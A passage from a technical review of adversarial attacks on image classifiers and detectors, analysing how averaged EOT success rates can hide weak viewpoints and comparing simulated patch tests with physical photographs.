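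He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance from each starting image to the decision boundary in many directions. In each direction, they moved away from the image in small steps until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. They used 1,000 random orthogonal directions for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, they used 784 such directions and their opposites, or 1,568 in total.

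Adversarial images made with the smallest possible distortion were close to the boundary in most directions, and crossing it usually restored the original label. This is the opposite of the pattern around natural images. These adversarial images have very little margin because they have barely crossed into the adversarial region.

A flat boundary cannot produce this result, because about half of all directions would lead away from it. The boundary must curve around the adversarial side, and in high dimensions a slight curve is enough. In n dimensions, noise of length r moves an image towards or away from a flat boundary by about r/√n, with equal probability. If the boundary curves around the image with an average radius R, sideways movement also brings the image closer to it by about r²/2R. For CIFAR-10, this second effect is larger when R is less than about 28 times r. It is similar for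 nearly every draw, so an image has enough margin to survive either almost all draws or almost none. This could explain the all-or-nothing results that Tabacof and Valle saw on ImageNet. It also fits the measurements of Paiton and colleagues, who found that in normally trained networks the boundary near the original image curved both towards and away from it, but away on average.

An attacker can make the region around an adversarial example more evenly adversarial by including nearby points in the optimisation. He et al. introduced OptMargin, an attack that optimises an image together with 19 copies, each shifted in a fixed random direction. They tested it against region classification, a defence that takes a vote over random points around the input, using 100 points per vote. The defence correctly labelled 95% of minimally distorted adversarial images on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10, but only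 1% and 5% of those made with OptMargin.

The wider margin required a larger distortion. The average root-mean-square change per pixel rose from 0.073 to 0.158 on MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, and from 0.82 to 1.13 on CIFAR-10, where it runs from 0 to 255. The OptMargin images were still less robust to random noise than natural images. He and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two, using the distances to the boundary and the labels beyond it, and it was right 90.4% of the time. An attack optimised over many nearby points can therefore produce an image that defeats a vote over random samples, even though the image's surroundings still differ measurably from those of a natural image.

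Making adversarial examples robust to one kind of change can also make them more robust to others. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) averaged an attack's gradients over Gaussian noise to smooth out small irregularities in the loss. They then rotated, blurred or compressed the images, or added more noise, and tested them on a different network. That network recovered the correct label less often than it did for ordinary attacks, even though the search had included only noise. These results are averages over many images, so they show a general gain in robustness but not whether each region became more uniform.

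### Success can vary irregularly with angle and shift

A smooth boundary in pixel space can still produce a complicated pattern in transformation-parameter space. As an image rotates, it follows a curved path through pixel space and can cross the boundary several times. The attack may then work at 10 degrees, fail at 15 and work again at 20.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated unaltered images from ImageNet, MNIST and CIFAR-10 by up to 30 degrees. The angles that fooled a classifier often formed several separate intervals, with correct answers in between. A box must cover one continuous range of angles, so a box that includes two of these intervals also includes the gap between them. A box can therefore be weak in the middle, away from the corner that Dimitrov and colleagues tested.

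Engstrom and colleagues also combined rotations with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They compared accuracy under one random transformation with accuracy under the worst of 775 combinations (31 angles and five shifts along each axis). "Augmented" means that they added random rotations and shifts during training.

| Data and training | Original images | One random transformation | Worst of 775 |
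|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, augmented | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |

These figures measure the classifier's robustness, so here the average hides successful attacks rather than failed ones. The standard MNIST network was right 94.2% of the time under random transformations, but about three-quarters of the images had at least one transformation setting that fooled it. Most images had only a few such settings, though roughly a tenth of the correctly labelled images were vulnerable at a fifth or more of the 775 settings.

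Augmented training nearly closed the gap on MNIST but left a large one on ImageNet. How uneven robustness is thus depends on the data and the training as well as the transformations, which is another reason not to apply the corner test's rate to other networks.

The irregular pattern also makes gradient searches over angles and shifts unreliable. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, a 200-step gradient search reduced accuracy only to 62.7%, while picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced it to 20.1%. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to the many places where the search gets stuck because every small move lowers the loss. Dimitrov and colleagues' adapted EOT search also followed gradients through geometric transformations, so a more thorough search might have found more than 24 boxes, or boxes with fewer weak corners.

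Averages over many images can hide similar changes. *Natural Jammers* (2026) studies natural images on which fragile patterns interfere with a classifier's prediction. Cropping up to 8% from the edges and resizing the images moved many of them into or out of this group, but its size stayed at about 2,200. The same kind of turnover occurred under mild blurring and on six other datasets. A tester who recorded only the total would conclude that cropping had almost no effect.

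## How much weakness can a high average hide?

In Dimitrov and colleagues' corner test, the adversarial regions scored 95.5% on average, but nine of the 24 had a corner where every sampled attack failed. Each of those corners took up a thousandth of its region. The same average could hide much larger areas of failure, and their maximum size can be calculated from it.

### A bound for any sub-region

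Let p be the EOT score of a region, and let v be the chance that one random draw from the region lands in a particular sub-region. The sub-region has its own score, s, and the rest of the region has a score q. The overall score is the weighted average of the two:

p = v·s + (1 − v)·q

No score can exceed 1, so s is lowest when q = 1, which means that every failure in the region lies inside the sub-region. Solving for s gives

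s ≥ max(0, (p − (1 − v)) / v)

With p = 0.955, failures make up 4.5% of the region. A sub-region with half of the probability must score at least 91%, and one with a tenth must score at least 55%. A sub-region with 4.5% of the probability or less can score zero. If the test samples three parameters uniformly, such a sub-region can be as large as a cube with sides 36% as long as the region's, since 0.36³ is about 0.045.

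A cube with sides 10% as long as the region's makes up only 0.1% of its volume. The region would have to score above 99.9% to rule out complete failure in such a cube, and at least 99.95% to guarantee that the cube scores at least 50%. The 90% threshold that Dimitrov and colleagues used is far too low for either purpose.

The share v measures probability, so it can be high even when an attack fails over much of the range of settings. Suppose a test draws tilts from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. About 4.6% of the draws exceed 20 degrees in either direction. An attack that fails at all of those tilts but succeeds at every smaller one would still score above 95%.

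A high average limits the total amount of weakness. At p = 0.955, parts that score 50% or less can make up at most 9% of the region, because at that size they would account for all the failures. If Dimitrov and colleagues had tested a randomly chosen cell of the same size in each of their 24 regions, they could have expected at most about two to score below 50%. They tested the cell at the corner nearest the original image, and 14 scored below 50%. A high average is therefore decent evidence about a random part of a region, but poor evidence about a part chosen for a reason, such as the view from a fixed camera.

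### A cube with one dead corner

Suppose a region has three parameters (angle, scale and shear), each rescaled to run from 0 for the mildest change to 1 for the strongest. The attack works everywhere except where all three parameters are below 0.3. That corner is a cube with a volume of 0.027, so the region scores 97.3%. If we divide the region into 1,000 cells with sides of 0.1, 27 score zero and the other 973 score 100%.

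The table compares cubes of increasing size, measured from the mildest corner and from the opposite one.

| Side of the cube | Share of the region | Score from the mildest corner | Score from the opposite corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 6.4% | 57.8% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 78.4% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% | 92.1% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

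Each score in the third column is the lowest the bound allows. A second region could have the same 97.3% average with its failures scattered evenly, so that each cell scored about 97.3%. The standard deviation of the individual results would be 16 percentage points in both regions, because for results that are either 0 or 1 it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average. Measures of the worst cells, such as tail statistics, would distinguish the two regions.

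Sorting the results by one parameter reveals only part of the weakness. Among settings in the lowest tenth of the angle range, the attack fails only if scale and shear are also below 0.3, which happens 9% of the time. A graph of success against angle would therefore dip no lower than 91%. Sorting by angle and scale together would give a minimum of 70%. The success rate of zero appears only when the tester sorts by all three parameters at once.

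### The bound is much weaker in pixel space

A box whose sides are a fraction a of the region's in each of n dimensions takes up a share aⁿ of the region's volume, which shrinks quickly as n grows. At a score of 95.5%, the largest box that can fail completely therefore has sides 0.045^(1/n) times as long as the region's. That is 4.5% of the region's width for one parameter, 36% for three, 99.6% for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and 99.9% for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

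A hyperbox in MNIST's pixel space could thus score 95.5% even if the attack worked only in a thin outer layer, about 0.2% of the width at each face, and the model correctly labelled everything further in. This is because almost all points in a high-dimensional box have at least one coordinate very close to its limit. A central box half as wide in every dimension holds about one part in 10^236 of the volume, so random sampling would in practice never draw an image from it.

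Trained networks may never produce regions this hollow. The calculation gives only the weakness that a score alone cannot rule out, and in pixel space a score rules out almost nothing about smaller boxes. Such regions are also hard to find by sampling. Dimitrov and colleagues ran their EOT comparison only on geometric transformations because the sampling method does not scale to high-dimensional pixel changes.

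### What more samples can reveal

So far we have taken p as known exactly. A tester has to estimate it from n random draws, and can miss a weak sub-region because no draw lands there. The chance that at least one draw lands in a sub-region with share v is 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. For v = 0.001, this chance is 9.5% with 100 draws and 63% with 1,000, and it takes 2,995 draws to reach 95%.

A tester learns little about a cell's score from a single draw. Collecting 100 draws in one of 1,000 cells takes about 100,000 random draws from the whole region, but a tester who already suspects a corner can draw 100 settings directly from it. Random sampling is also a slow way to visit every cell, because many draws land in cells already visited. Reaching all 1,000 cells takes about 7,500 random draws on average, compared with 1,000 if the tester chooses one setting from each cell.

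A perfect record can also mislead. By the rule of three, if none of n draws fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is the failure rate f at which all n draws would succeed only 5% of the time, so (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n when f is small. After 100 successes out of 100, the failure rate could be 3%, enough for a dead cube with sides 31% as long as the region's. After 1,000 successes without a failure, the sides could still be 14% as long, and after 3,000 they could be 10%.

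Cohen and colleagues use the exact form of this limit for randomised smoothing. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit on that label's probability is α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. The limit approaches 1 so slowly that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes on the order of 100,000 samples, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label.

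When some draws fail, an exact binomial interval replaces the rule of three. A 95% interval excludes success rates so low that the probability of getting at least the observed number of successes would be below 2.5%, and rates so high that the probability of getting at most that number would be below 2.5%. The interval is 94.0% to 96.7% for 955 successes in 1,000 draws, and 95.4% to 95.6% for 95,500 successes in 100,000 draws.

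The extra 99,000 draws hardly change what the tester can conclude about a sub-region. At the lower end of the first interval, the largest possible dead cube has sides 39% as long as the region's, and at the lower end of the second, 36%. Even infinitely many draws would leave the figure at 36%, because a true score of exactly 95.5% allows a dead cube that large.

Extra draws help more if the tester saves the transformation parameters. In the cube with one dead corner, 1,000 draws would produce about 27 failures, all with angle, scale and shear below 0.3. Scattered failures would almost never cluster this way, so the tester would easily spot the dead corner. Very small samples can miss the corner entirely, since 100 draws from this cube would include no failures 6.5% of the time.

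### Gaussian noise makes the average change smoothly

The sub-region bound assumes nothing about how a test draws its samples. For Gaussian noise, mathematicians can prove more. Suppose a tester adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an adversarial image x, and a share p of the noisy copies receive the attacker's label. If the tester then moves x by an L2 distance r and adds fresh noise of the same strength, the new score is at least

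Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.95, moving the image by half of σ leaves a score of at least 87%. Moving it by σ leaves at least 74%, and moving it by 1.645σ leaves at least 50%.

Cohen and colleagues derive this bound by finding the classifier that would make the score fall furthest. The attack must succeed on a share p of the original noisy copies, but on as few of the shifted copies as possible. The shifted copies are most concentrated, relative to the original ones, far out in the direction of the move. The worst classifier therefore puts all the failures on that side, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, and moving the image towards it by r shortens that distance by r, which gives the formula.

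Salman, Li and colleagues prove a more general form of this smoothness result in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). For any classifier, the score transformed by Φ⁻¹ can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Their proof covers averages of the classifier's probabilities as well as averages of results counted as 0 or 1. A score near 95% can fall only slowly at first, by at most about one percentage point over a distance of 0.1σ.

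A classifier with a flat boundary reaches the bound exactly, so no one can improve the bound without more information. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes the resulting certificate as the tightest possible when only the probability under a single noise distribution is known.

### Most noisy copies are close to a failure

How often an attack fails under Gaussian noise also limits how far it can be from the nearest point where it fails. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied the errors classifiers make on noisy versions of natural images. Their argument rests on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any set of points, so we can also apply it to the points where an attack fails.

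Suppose the attack fails on a share μ of the noisy copies, and we expand the set of failures to include every point within a distance ε of it. The inequality states that, among all sets with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability from this expansion. At p = 0.95, the set of failures has a probability of 5%. A half-space with that probability begins 1.645σ from the centre of the noise, so expanding it by 1.645σ moves its boundary to the centre, and it then covers half of the noisy copies. The set of failures must cover at least as much after the same expansion, so at least half of the noisy copies lie within 1.645σ of a failure. By the same formula, at least 95% lie within 3.29σ.

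These distances are short compared with the noise, which has a typical length of σ√n. For CIFAR-10 this is about 55σ, and half of the copies have a failure within 3% of that length. Lowering the failure rate to one in a million would raise the distance only to 4.75σ, or 9% of the noise's length.

Ford and colleagues show the effect of dimension with a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1. The nearest error is 0.23 from the original image in any number of dimensions. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, so most noisy copies are closer to the original than the nearest error is. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

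They then tested whether neural networks come near the theoretical limit. For each test image they drew 1,000 noisy copies, ran a 200-step search for the error nearest to each copy, and took the median distance. All five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models came close to the limit, including one trained on adversarial examples. The search can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter.

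An MNIST network trained on adversarial examples resisted small changes better than an ordinary network, but it was less accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, scoring 78.2% against 96.9%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. These measurements all concern errors around natural images, so they do not establish how close real adversarial regions come to the limit.

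### Why small sub-regions remain unprotected

The smoothness result compares averages over two noise distributions of equal width. It shows that the average cannot drop sharply when the distribution shifts slightly, but a small sub-region corresponds to a much narrower distribution, whose average can be very different.

In high dimensions the difference can be extreme even when the second cloud is only slightly narrower. Cohen and colleagues point out that a high-dimensional Gaussian has almost no probability near its centre. For CIFAR-10, noise of strength σ nearly always has a length between 53σ and 58σ. At strength 0.9σ, the length is nearly always between 47σ and 52.5σ. An attack that fails within 52.65σ of the image and works everywhere beyond would score above 99.9% under the stronger noise and below 0.1% under the weaker. The smoothness result allows this because it applies to one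 noise strength at a time.

Such a hollow region is an extreme case, and the nearly flat boundaries Ford and colleagues found suggest it is not typical. But a high average can also hide weakness when the boundary is flat. With p = 0.95, the attack can fail everywhere beyond a plane 1.645σ from the image. Every sub-region beyond that plane then scores zero, and both Gaussian results hold exactly.

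The isoperimetric result also describes how close failures are, but not how they are arranged. The failures near most noisy copies could form a large solid block or many thin pockets scattered through the region. To find out whether a particular sub-region is weak, a tester still has to sample it directly or prove something about it.

### From pixels to angles and other parameters

The smoothness result also applies to transformation parameters if the test draws them from a bell curve. Suppose a test draws camera angles from a bell curve centred on 10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and the attack scores 95%. If the centre moved to 12.5 degrees, the attack would still score at least 87%, but at 20 degrees the guaranteed minimum would drop to 36%. The result therefore gives some protection against a modest shift in the distribution, but it doesn't rule out a narrow gap, since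 the attack could fail at every angle within 0.3 degrees of 10 and still score 95%.

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of argument to certify classifiers against transformations. Its smoothed classifier applies random transformations to an image that an attacker may already have transformed. For blur, brightness and shifts, two changes in a row amount to one larger change, so the attacker's choice only moves the centre of the random parameters. Rotation and scaling are harder because a computer must interpolate between pixels each time, so rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by 30 degrees.

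For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues combine samples with a bound on the gaps between them. They rotate the image to many angles and use Gaussian pixel noise to compute a certified L2 radius at each one. They then bound the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sampled one. If this bound is smaller than the certified radius, the smoothed classifier's label holds at every angle in the range, including those between samples. On ImageNet, they certified a correct label for 30.4% of test images over all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

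## Do EOT-style estimates predict what happens to physical objects?

EOT-style tests of a printed patch on a real object use images that only approximate what a camera would record. Comparisons with photographs show that such a test can get the average roughly right but be badly wrong about particular viewpoints.

### A matched comparison with photographs

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang compared two ways of predicting a printed patch's success with photographs of the real thing. They used seven scenes, each built around one object. Three of the objects were traffic signs, and the other four were everyday items such as a laptop and a book. Each scene had about 305 images on average. They proceeded as follows:

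1. They photographed the unaltered object from many sides and rebuilt the scene with 3D Gaussian splatting. This method represents a scene as a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, which a computer can render from new viewpoints.
2. They chose one view, the anchor view, and optimised a patch in it so that a classifier would give the object a chosen wrong label.
3. They embedded the patch in the reconstruction. Blobs already on the object's surface could change colour and opacity but not position, and new blobs supplied the fine detail of the pattern.
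4. They printed the same patch, attached it to the real object and photographed it from many positions. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's pose and rendered the reconstruction from the same pose.

The third step is the hardest, because only the anchor view shows the patch. Many 3D arrangements would look right from that view, including a patch that floats in front of the object. Yuan and Zhang therefore fitted a plane to the object's visible front, kept the new blobs close to it, and penalised any change in how the rest of the scene looked from other viewpoints.

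Their baseline uses the usual shortcut in EOT-style testing, which is to warp the flat patch to match the viewpoint and paste it onto a rendering of the clean scene. Both methods use the same patch, reconstruction and poses, so they differ only in how they insert the patch into the image. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Warped patch (baseline) | Embedded patch (*AdvScene*) |
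|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| 3 m or more | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| 3 m or more | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
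| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The baseline was 6.5 percentage points too high overall, but 60 points too high for close, oblique views. It was 2 to 16 points too low in six of the eight groups, which offset much of the overestimate in the overall figure. Sampling error cannot explain the result for close, oblique views, because measuring a success rate of 0.19% takes more than 500 photographs.

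The baseline's success rate barely changed with viewing angle. Within 3 m, it stayed between 44% and 60%, while the rate in the photographs ranged from almost 0% to 67%. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to the warped patch keeping a front-facing look that a real patch loses when the camera sees it from the side. That cannot fully explain the results, since the photographs show the highest success rate of all at 45 degrees or more from 1 to 3 m away. Each group pools several scenes, so the two oblique groups may contain different objects, and an average within a group can mislead just as an average over the whole table can.

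The embedded patch did much better within 3 m, with errors of at most about 5 points. Beyond 3 m it overestimated success by 17 and 15 points, and the simple warp came closer to the photographs. Yuan and Zhang suggest that the object covers fewer pixels at those distances, so small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated pose matter more. They base their later conclusions on the shorter distances.

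They summarise agreement as 100% minus the gap between the overall success rates, which gives 99.30% for the embedded patch and 93.54% for the warp. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure too. If we instead average the size of the gap over the eight groups, the embedded patch is off by 6 points and the warp by 19. The embedded patch still predicts clearly better than the warp, but 99.30% overstates how well it predicts the result for a particular view.

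### Mismatch and averaging are separate errors

The table shows both distribution mismatch and averaging error, and correcting one does not correct the other. The gap between the warp and the photographs comes from mismatch, because the warp produces a different image from the camera's at the same pose. A perfect renderer would remove this gap and give the true average of 45.26%, but that average would still describe most views poorly, since only one of the eight groups has a success rate within 10 points of it.

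Sorting the baseline's results by distance and angle would remove much of the averaging error but not the mismatch with the physical results. The baseline's highest success rate, 59.85%, is for close, oblique views, where the real patch almost never worked. A defender who used the baseline to position a camera would therefore avoid the only viewpoint in the table where the patch is nearly harmless.

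Printing and photography also change a patch's colours. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that, on average, 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patches and their printed versions, and that consecutive captures of the same scene also differed. It concludes that attackers should optimise patches in the physical world. The share of changed pixels is a poor measure of the effect on a classifier, because a tiny change can count as much as a large one. In the seven scenes of *AdvScene*, the embedded patch copied the digital colours and still came close to the photographs within 3 m, so geometry seems to have caused most of the baseline's error at those distances.

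### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang propose reporting where a patch works instead of a single success rate. They define its operational envelope as the set of viewing conditions under which the attack succeeds:

ℰ = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one viewing condition, Θ is the set of all conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Nine numbers describe each condition. Three give the camera's direction and tilt (yaw, pitch and roll), three give its position relative to the object (azimuth, elevation and distance), and three give its zoom and the image's horizontal and vertical shift. An EOT score is the probability that a condition drawn at random from Θ lies inside the envelope.

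To study envelopes on a larger scale, Yuan and Zhang used 59 scenes from CO3D, a dataset of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo Open Dataset. They varied one of the nine numbers at a time, using 91 values with three noisy variants of each, for a total of 2,457 views per scene. For attacks where any wrong answer or a missed object counts as a success, they subtracted the failure rate for the same views without the patch, because a classifier can misclassify an object seen from an awkward angle even without an attack.

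In the object scenes, targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and weakened sharply as the camera turned, moved around the object, changed distance or shifted the object within the frame. Rolling the camera mattered less because it leaves the visible area of the patch almost unchanged. Zooming in helped until the effect levelled off or the frame cut out the surroundings. Untargeted attacks, and attacks that hide an object from a detector, worked over a wider range of views but also weakened away from the anchor view. A larger patch raised the success rate, but attacks still failed at unfavourable distances and angles.

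The driving scenes produced lopsided envelopes. A car passes a roadside sign along one path, and the anchor view was not frontal, so the sign became more oblique only when the camera moved in one direction. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR had different envelopes for the same views. A targeted patch optimised for an object in one scene had almost no effect on objects of the same type in other scenes. A measured envelope therefore applies to one combination of patch, scene and model.

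These envelopes are less complete than the definition suggests, because varying one parameter at a time can miss failures that require a combination of changes, like those in the cube with one dead corner. Testing every combination, with 91 values for each parameter, would take about 4 × 10^17 views per scene. The driving results also lack direct physical support. The matched photographs tested a classifier, while the driving tests used detectors. The predictions were reliable only within 3 m, and a car has to read a sign from much further away.

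### How wider EOT ranges change the envelope

Yuan and Zhang also optimised patches with four strengths of EOT and measured the envelope of each on the object scenes. The table lists the main settings. Stronger EOT also added more blur, noise, compression and colour variation.

| EOT strength | Views per step | Rotation | Scale | Shift | Resulting envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | anchor view only | none | none | none | Almost no success away from the anchor view |
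| Weak | 4 | up to 5° either way | 0.95 to 1.05 | up to 3 pixels | Slightly better |
| Strong | 8 | up to 20° either way | 0.7 to 1.25 | up to 12 pixels | Much wider in distance and angle |
| Very strong | 16 | up to 30° either way | 0.6 to 1.4 | up to 18 pixels | About the same as strong, with no consistent gain |

Wider ranges helped up to a point. The number of views per step doubled along with the ranges, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from the ranges alone.

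Most of the benefit came from geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifts and scaling). Patches optimised with only these changes did nearly as well as full-EOT patches across viewing angles, but held up less well across distances. Patches optimised only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, had success rates close to zero in most views. Penalties that favour printable colours, smooth patterns or small pixel changes hardly altered the envelope.

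EOT is thus useful for building a physical attack, even though an EOT-style warp gave poor estimates of how well the finished patches worked. Testing a patch has a much stricter requirement than building one, because each simulated view has to match the camera's, rather than the views being varied enough to produce a robust pattern.

### APRICOT and the effect of patch size

Earlier benchmarks addressed the gap between simulation and reality on a larger scale but with less control. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) printed 60 patches, and 20 volunteers took 1,011 photographs of them in public places. The team had optimised each patch with EOT, over all rotations and a wide range of sizes, to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as an apple or a person.

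They also inserted the patches digitally into ordinary photographs and compared the results. The table shows how often a patch produced its target label on the detector it was designed for. "Small" means the patch covered less than 10% of the image.

| Detector | Digital, all sizes | Photographs, all sizes | Digital, small | Photographs, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
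| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Across all patch sizes, success was at least two-thirds lower in the photographs than in the digital tests. But the patches were small in 94% of the photographs and only about a third of the digital tests. Among small patches, targeted success was low in both settings, and for Faster R-CNN it was higher in the photographs. Much of the apparent loss therefore comes from how far away the volunteers stood. More digital samples from the same range of sizes would not have revealed this distribution mismatch.

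Printing, lighting and other real conditions may still have weakened the attacks. When any false detection on the patch counted as a success, the success rate for small patches fell from 80% in digital images to 41% in photographs on Faster R-CNN, from 53% to 14% on SSD and from 61% to 27% on RetinaNet. Size may explain part of this drop too, since the patch typically covered about 2% of a photograph but at least 5% of a digital image.

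Braunegg and colleagues also sorted the photographs by viewing angle. For patches aimed at Faster R-CNN, the targeted success rate on that detector was 21% nearly head-on, 16% at 5 to 45 degrees, and zero in the nine photographs beyond 45 degrees. Only about 1.5% of the whole collection was taken from beyond 45 degrees. Failing in all of those photographs would lower an attack's overall success rate by at most about 1.5 points, so the overall rate is almost no guide to how well an attack works at such angles.

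The choice of success measure can reverse the result. Faster R-CNN produced some false detection in 78% of the same nine oblique photographs, compared with 42% of the less oblique ones. Nine photographs are too few for a reliable estimate, but a patch may fail to produce its target and still cause other false detections.

### REAP and the effect of lighting

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) digitally added patches to street photographs containing 14,651 real signs. They fitted a perspective transformation to each sign and estimated its brightness and contrast by comparing it with a standard image of the same type of sign, so that any patch could be drawn on it at the right angle and in similar light. To choose these methods, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the drawn patches with the printed ones. This checked the patch's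 appearance and position, whereas the matched photographs in *AdvScene* checked the classifier's response.

Hingun and colleagues compared this benchmark with a simpler test, which pasted a standard picture of a sign onto a background and rotated it by up to 15 degrees. On Faster R-CNN, a 10-inch-square patch hid or disguised the sign in 73.1% of cases in the simpler test and 39.2% in the realistic benchmark. The figures were 88.6% and 38.9% on YOLOF, and 56.9% and 28.0% on DINO. With two 10-by-20-inch patches, the gap narrowed to between 13 and 18 percentage points.

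The simple test gave the higher success rate in all 18 combinations of detector and patch size. It also poorly predicted which types of sign were most vulnerable, so subtracting a fixed amount from its results would not correct them. Yuan and Zhang's warped patches, by contrast, understated the attack in most groups of views, so digital tests do not always exaggerate an attack.

Lighting mattered more than geometry in this benchmark. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, attack success rose by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 points on Faster R-CNN, because many patches were then too bright for the scene. *AdvScene* does not test changes in lighting, shadows or weather, so its envelopes leave out a factor that may matter as much as viewpoint.

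Adding random colour changes or noise during optimisation did not help the attacker. Faster R-CNN missed between 15.4% and 16.1% of signs at every strength tested. This agrees with the finding in *AdvScene* that geometric changes account for most of EOT's benefit. It also suggests that including a factor in optimisation can do little to strengthen a patch, even when that factor matters a great deal for measuring it.

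### What recent tests find at different distances and angles

Several recent studies report how often physical attacks succeed at different distances and angles, which is more informative than the single overall success rates given for the printed turtle and baseball. The studies' results differ, partly because they cover different ranges of distance and angle.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 30 patches designed to hide people, at 3, 6 and 9 m and at angles from −90 to 90 degrees. Average precision for people, which is higher when a detector finds them more reliably, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew to 9 m, so the patches became weaker with distance. On detectors with defences, the scores were 30% to 50% lower within 30 degrees of head-on than at other angles, so the patches worked best from the front. The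 test used 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light.

Success also fell with distance for the traffic-sign patches in *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, both head-on and from 15 degrees to either side. The attack succeeded 78.3% of the time overall on the classifier it was designed for, and this rate hardly varied with angle. This does not conflict with the collapse in close, oblique views in *AdvScene*, because Ji and colleagues tested no angle beyond 15 degrees.

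*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend with distance, with patches working better at 1 to 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. Volunteers wore patches 24 cm square at the same three distances, facing the camera or turned 30 degrees to either side. Yan and colleagues ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. If the true success rate is 80%, the typical sampling error for 20 trials is 9 percentage points, so moderate differences between combinations could be due to chance.

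The patch's size in the image may explain part of the disagreement. At 0.5 m, a patch 24 cm wide fills about 27 degrees of the camera's view, and the camera may see only part of the person. Attackers usually optimise such patches on pictures of whole people, where the patch looks much smaller. If the printed A4 signs are 21 cm wide, photographing them from 0.5 to 1.5 m is like photographing a 60 cm road sign from 1.4 to 4.3 m, much closer than most drivers get. Distances in metres are therefore hard to compare between studies unless the studies also report how much of the image the patch or sign covers.

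Success can also vary irregularly. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) displayed patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, so they could swap patches without moving anything else. They worked in a laboratory with controlled lighting and used a blank screen and random noise as controls. They tested distances from 2 to 9 m, horizontal angles of up to 45 degrees either way and vertical angles of up to 20 degrees.

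The patches generally weakened with distance, but the results had large spikes, and Bagley and colleagues call the patches' performance "erratic". They expected the attack to be strongest head-on and to fade steadily to either side, but this was only roughly true, and some patches kept working at extreme angles. Tests at a few widely spaced positions could easily miss such peaks and dips. The controls were also important because the detector became less confident about the cardboard figures at longer distances even without an adversarial patch.

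Many physical tests are still small. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports an attack on a speed limit sign that four classifiers misread in 10 of 16 cases. The 16 cases come from photographs at four distances, between 76 and 458 cm. Even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 35% to 85%.

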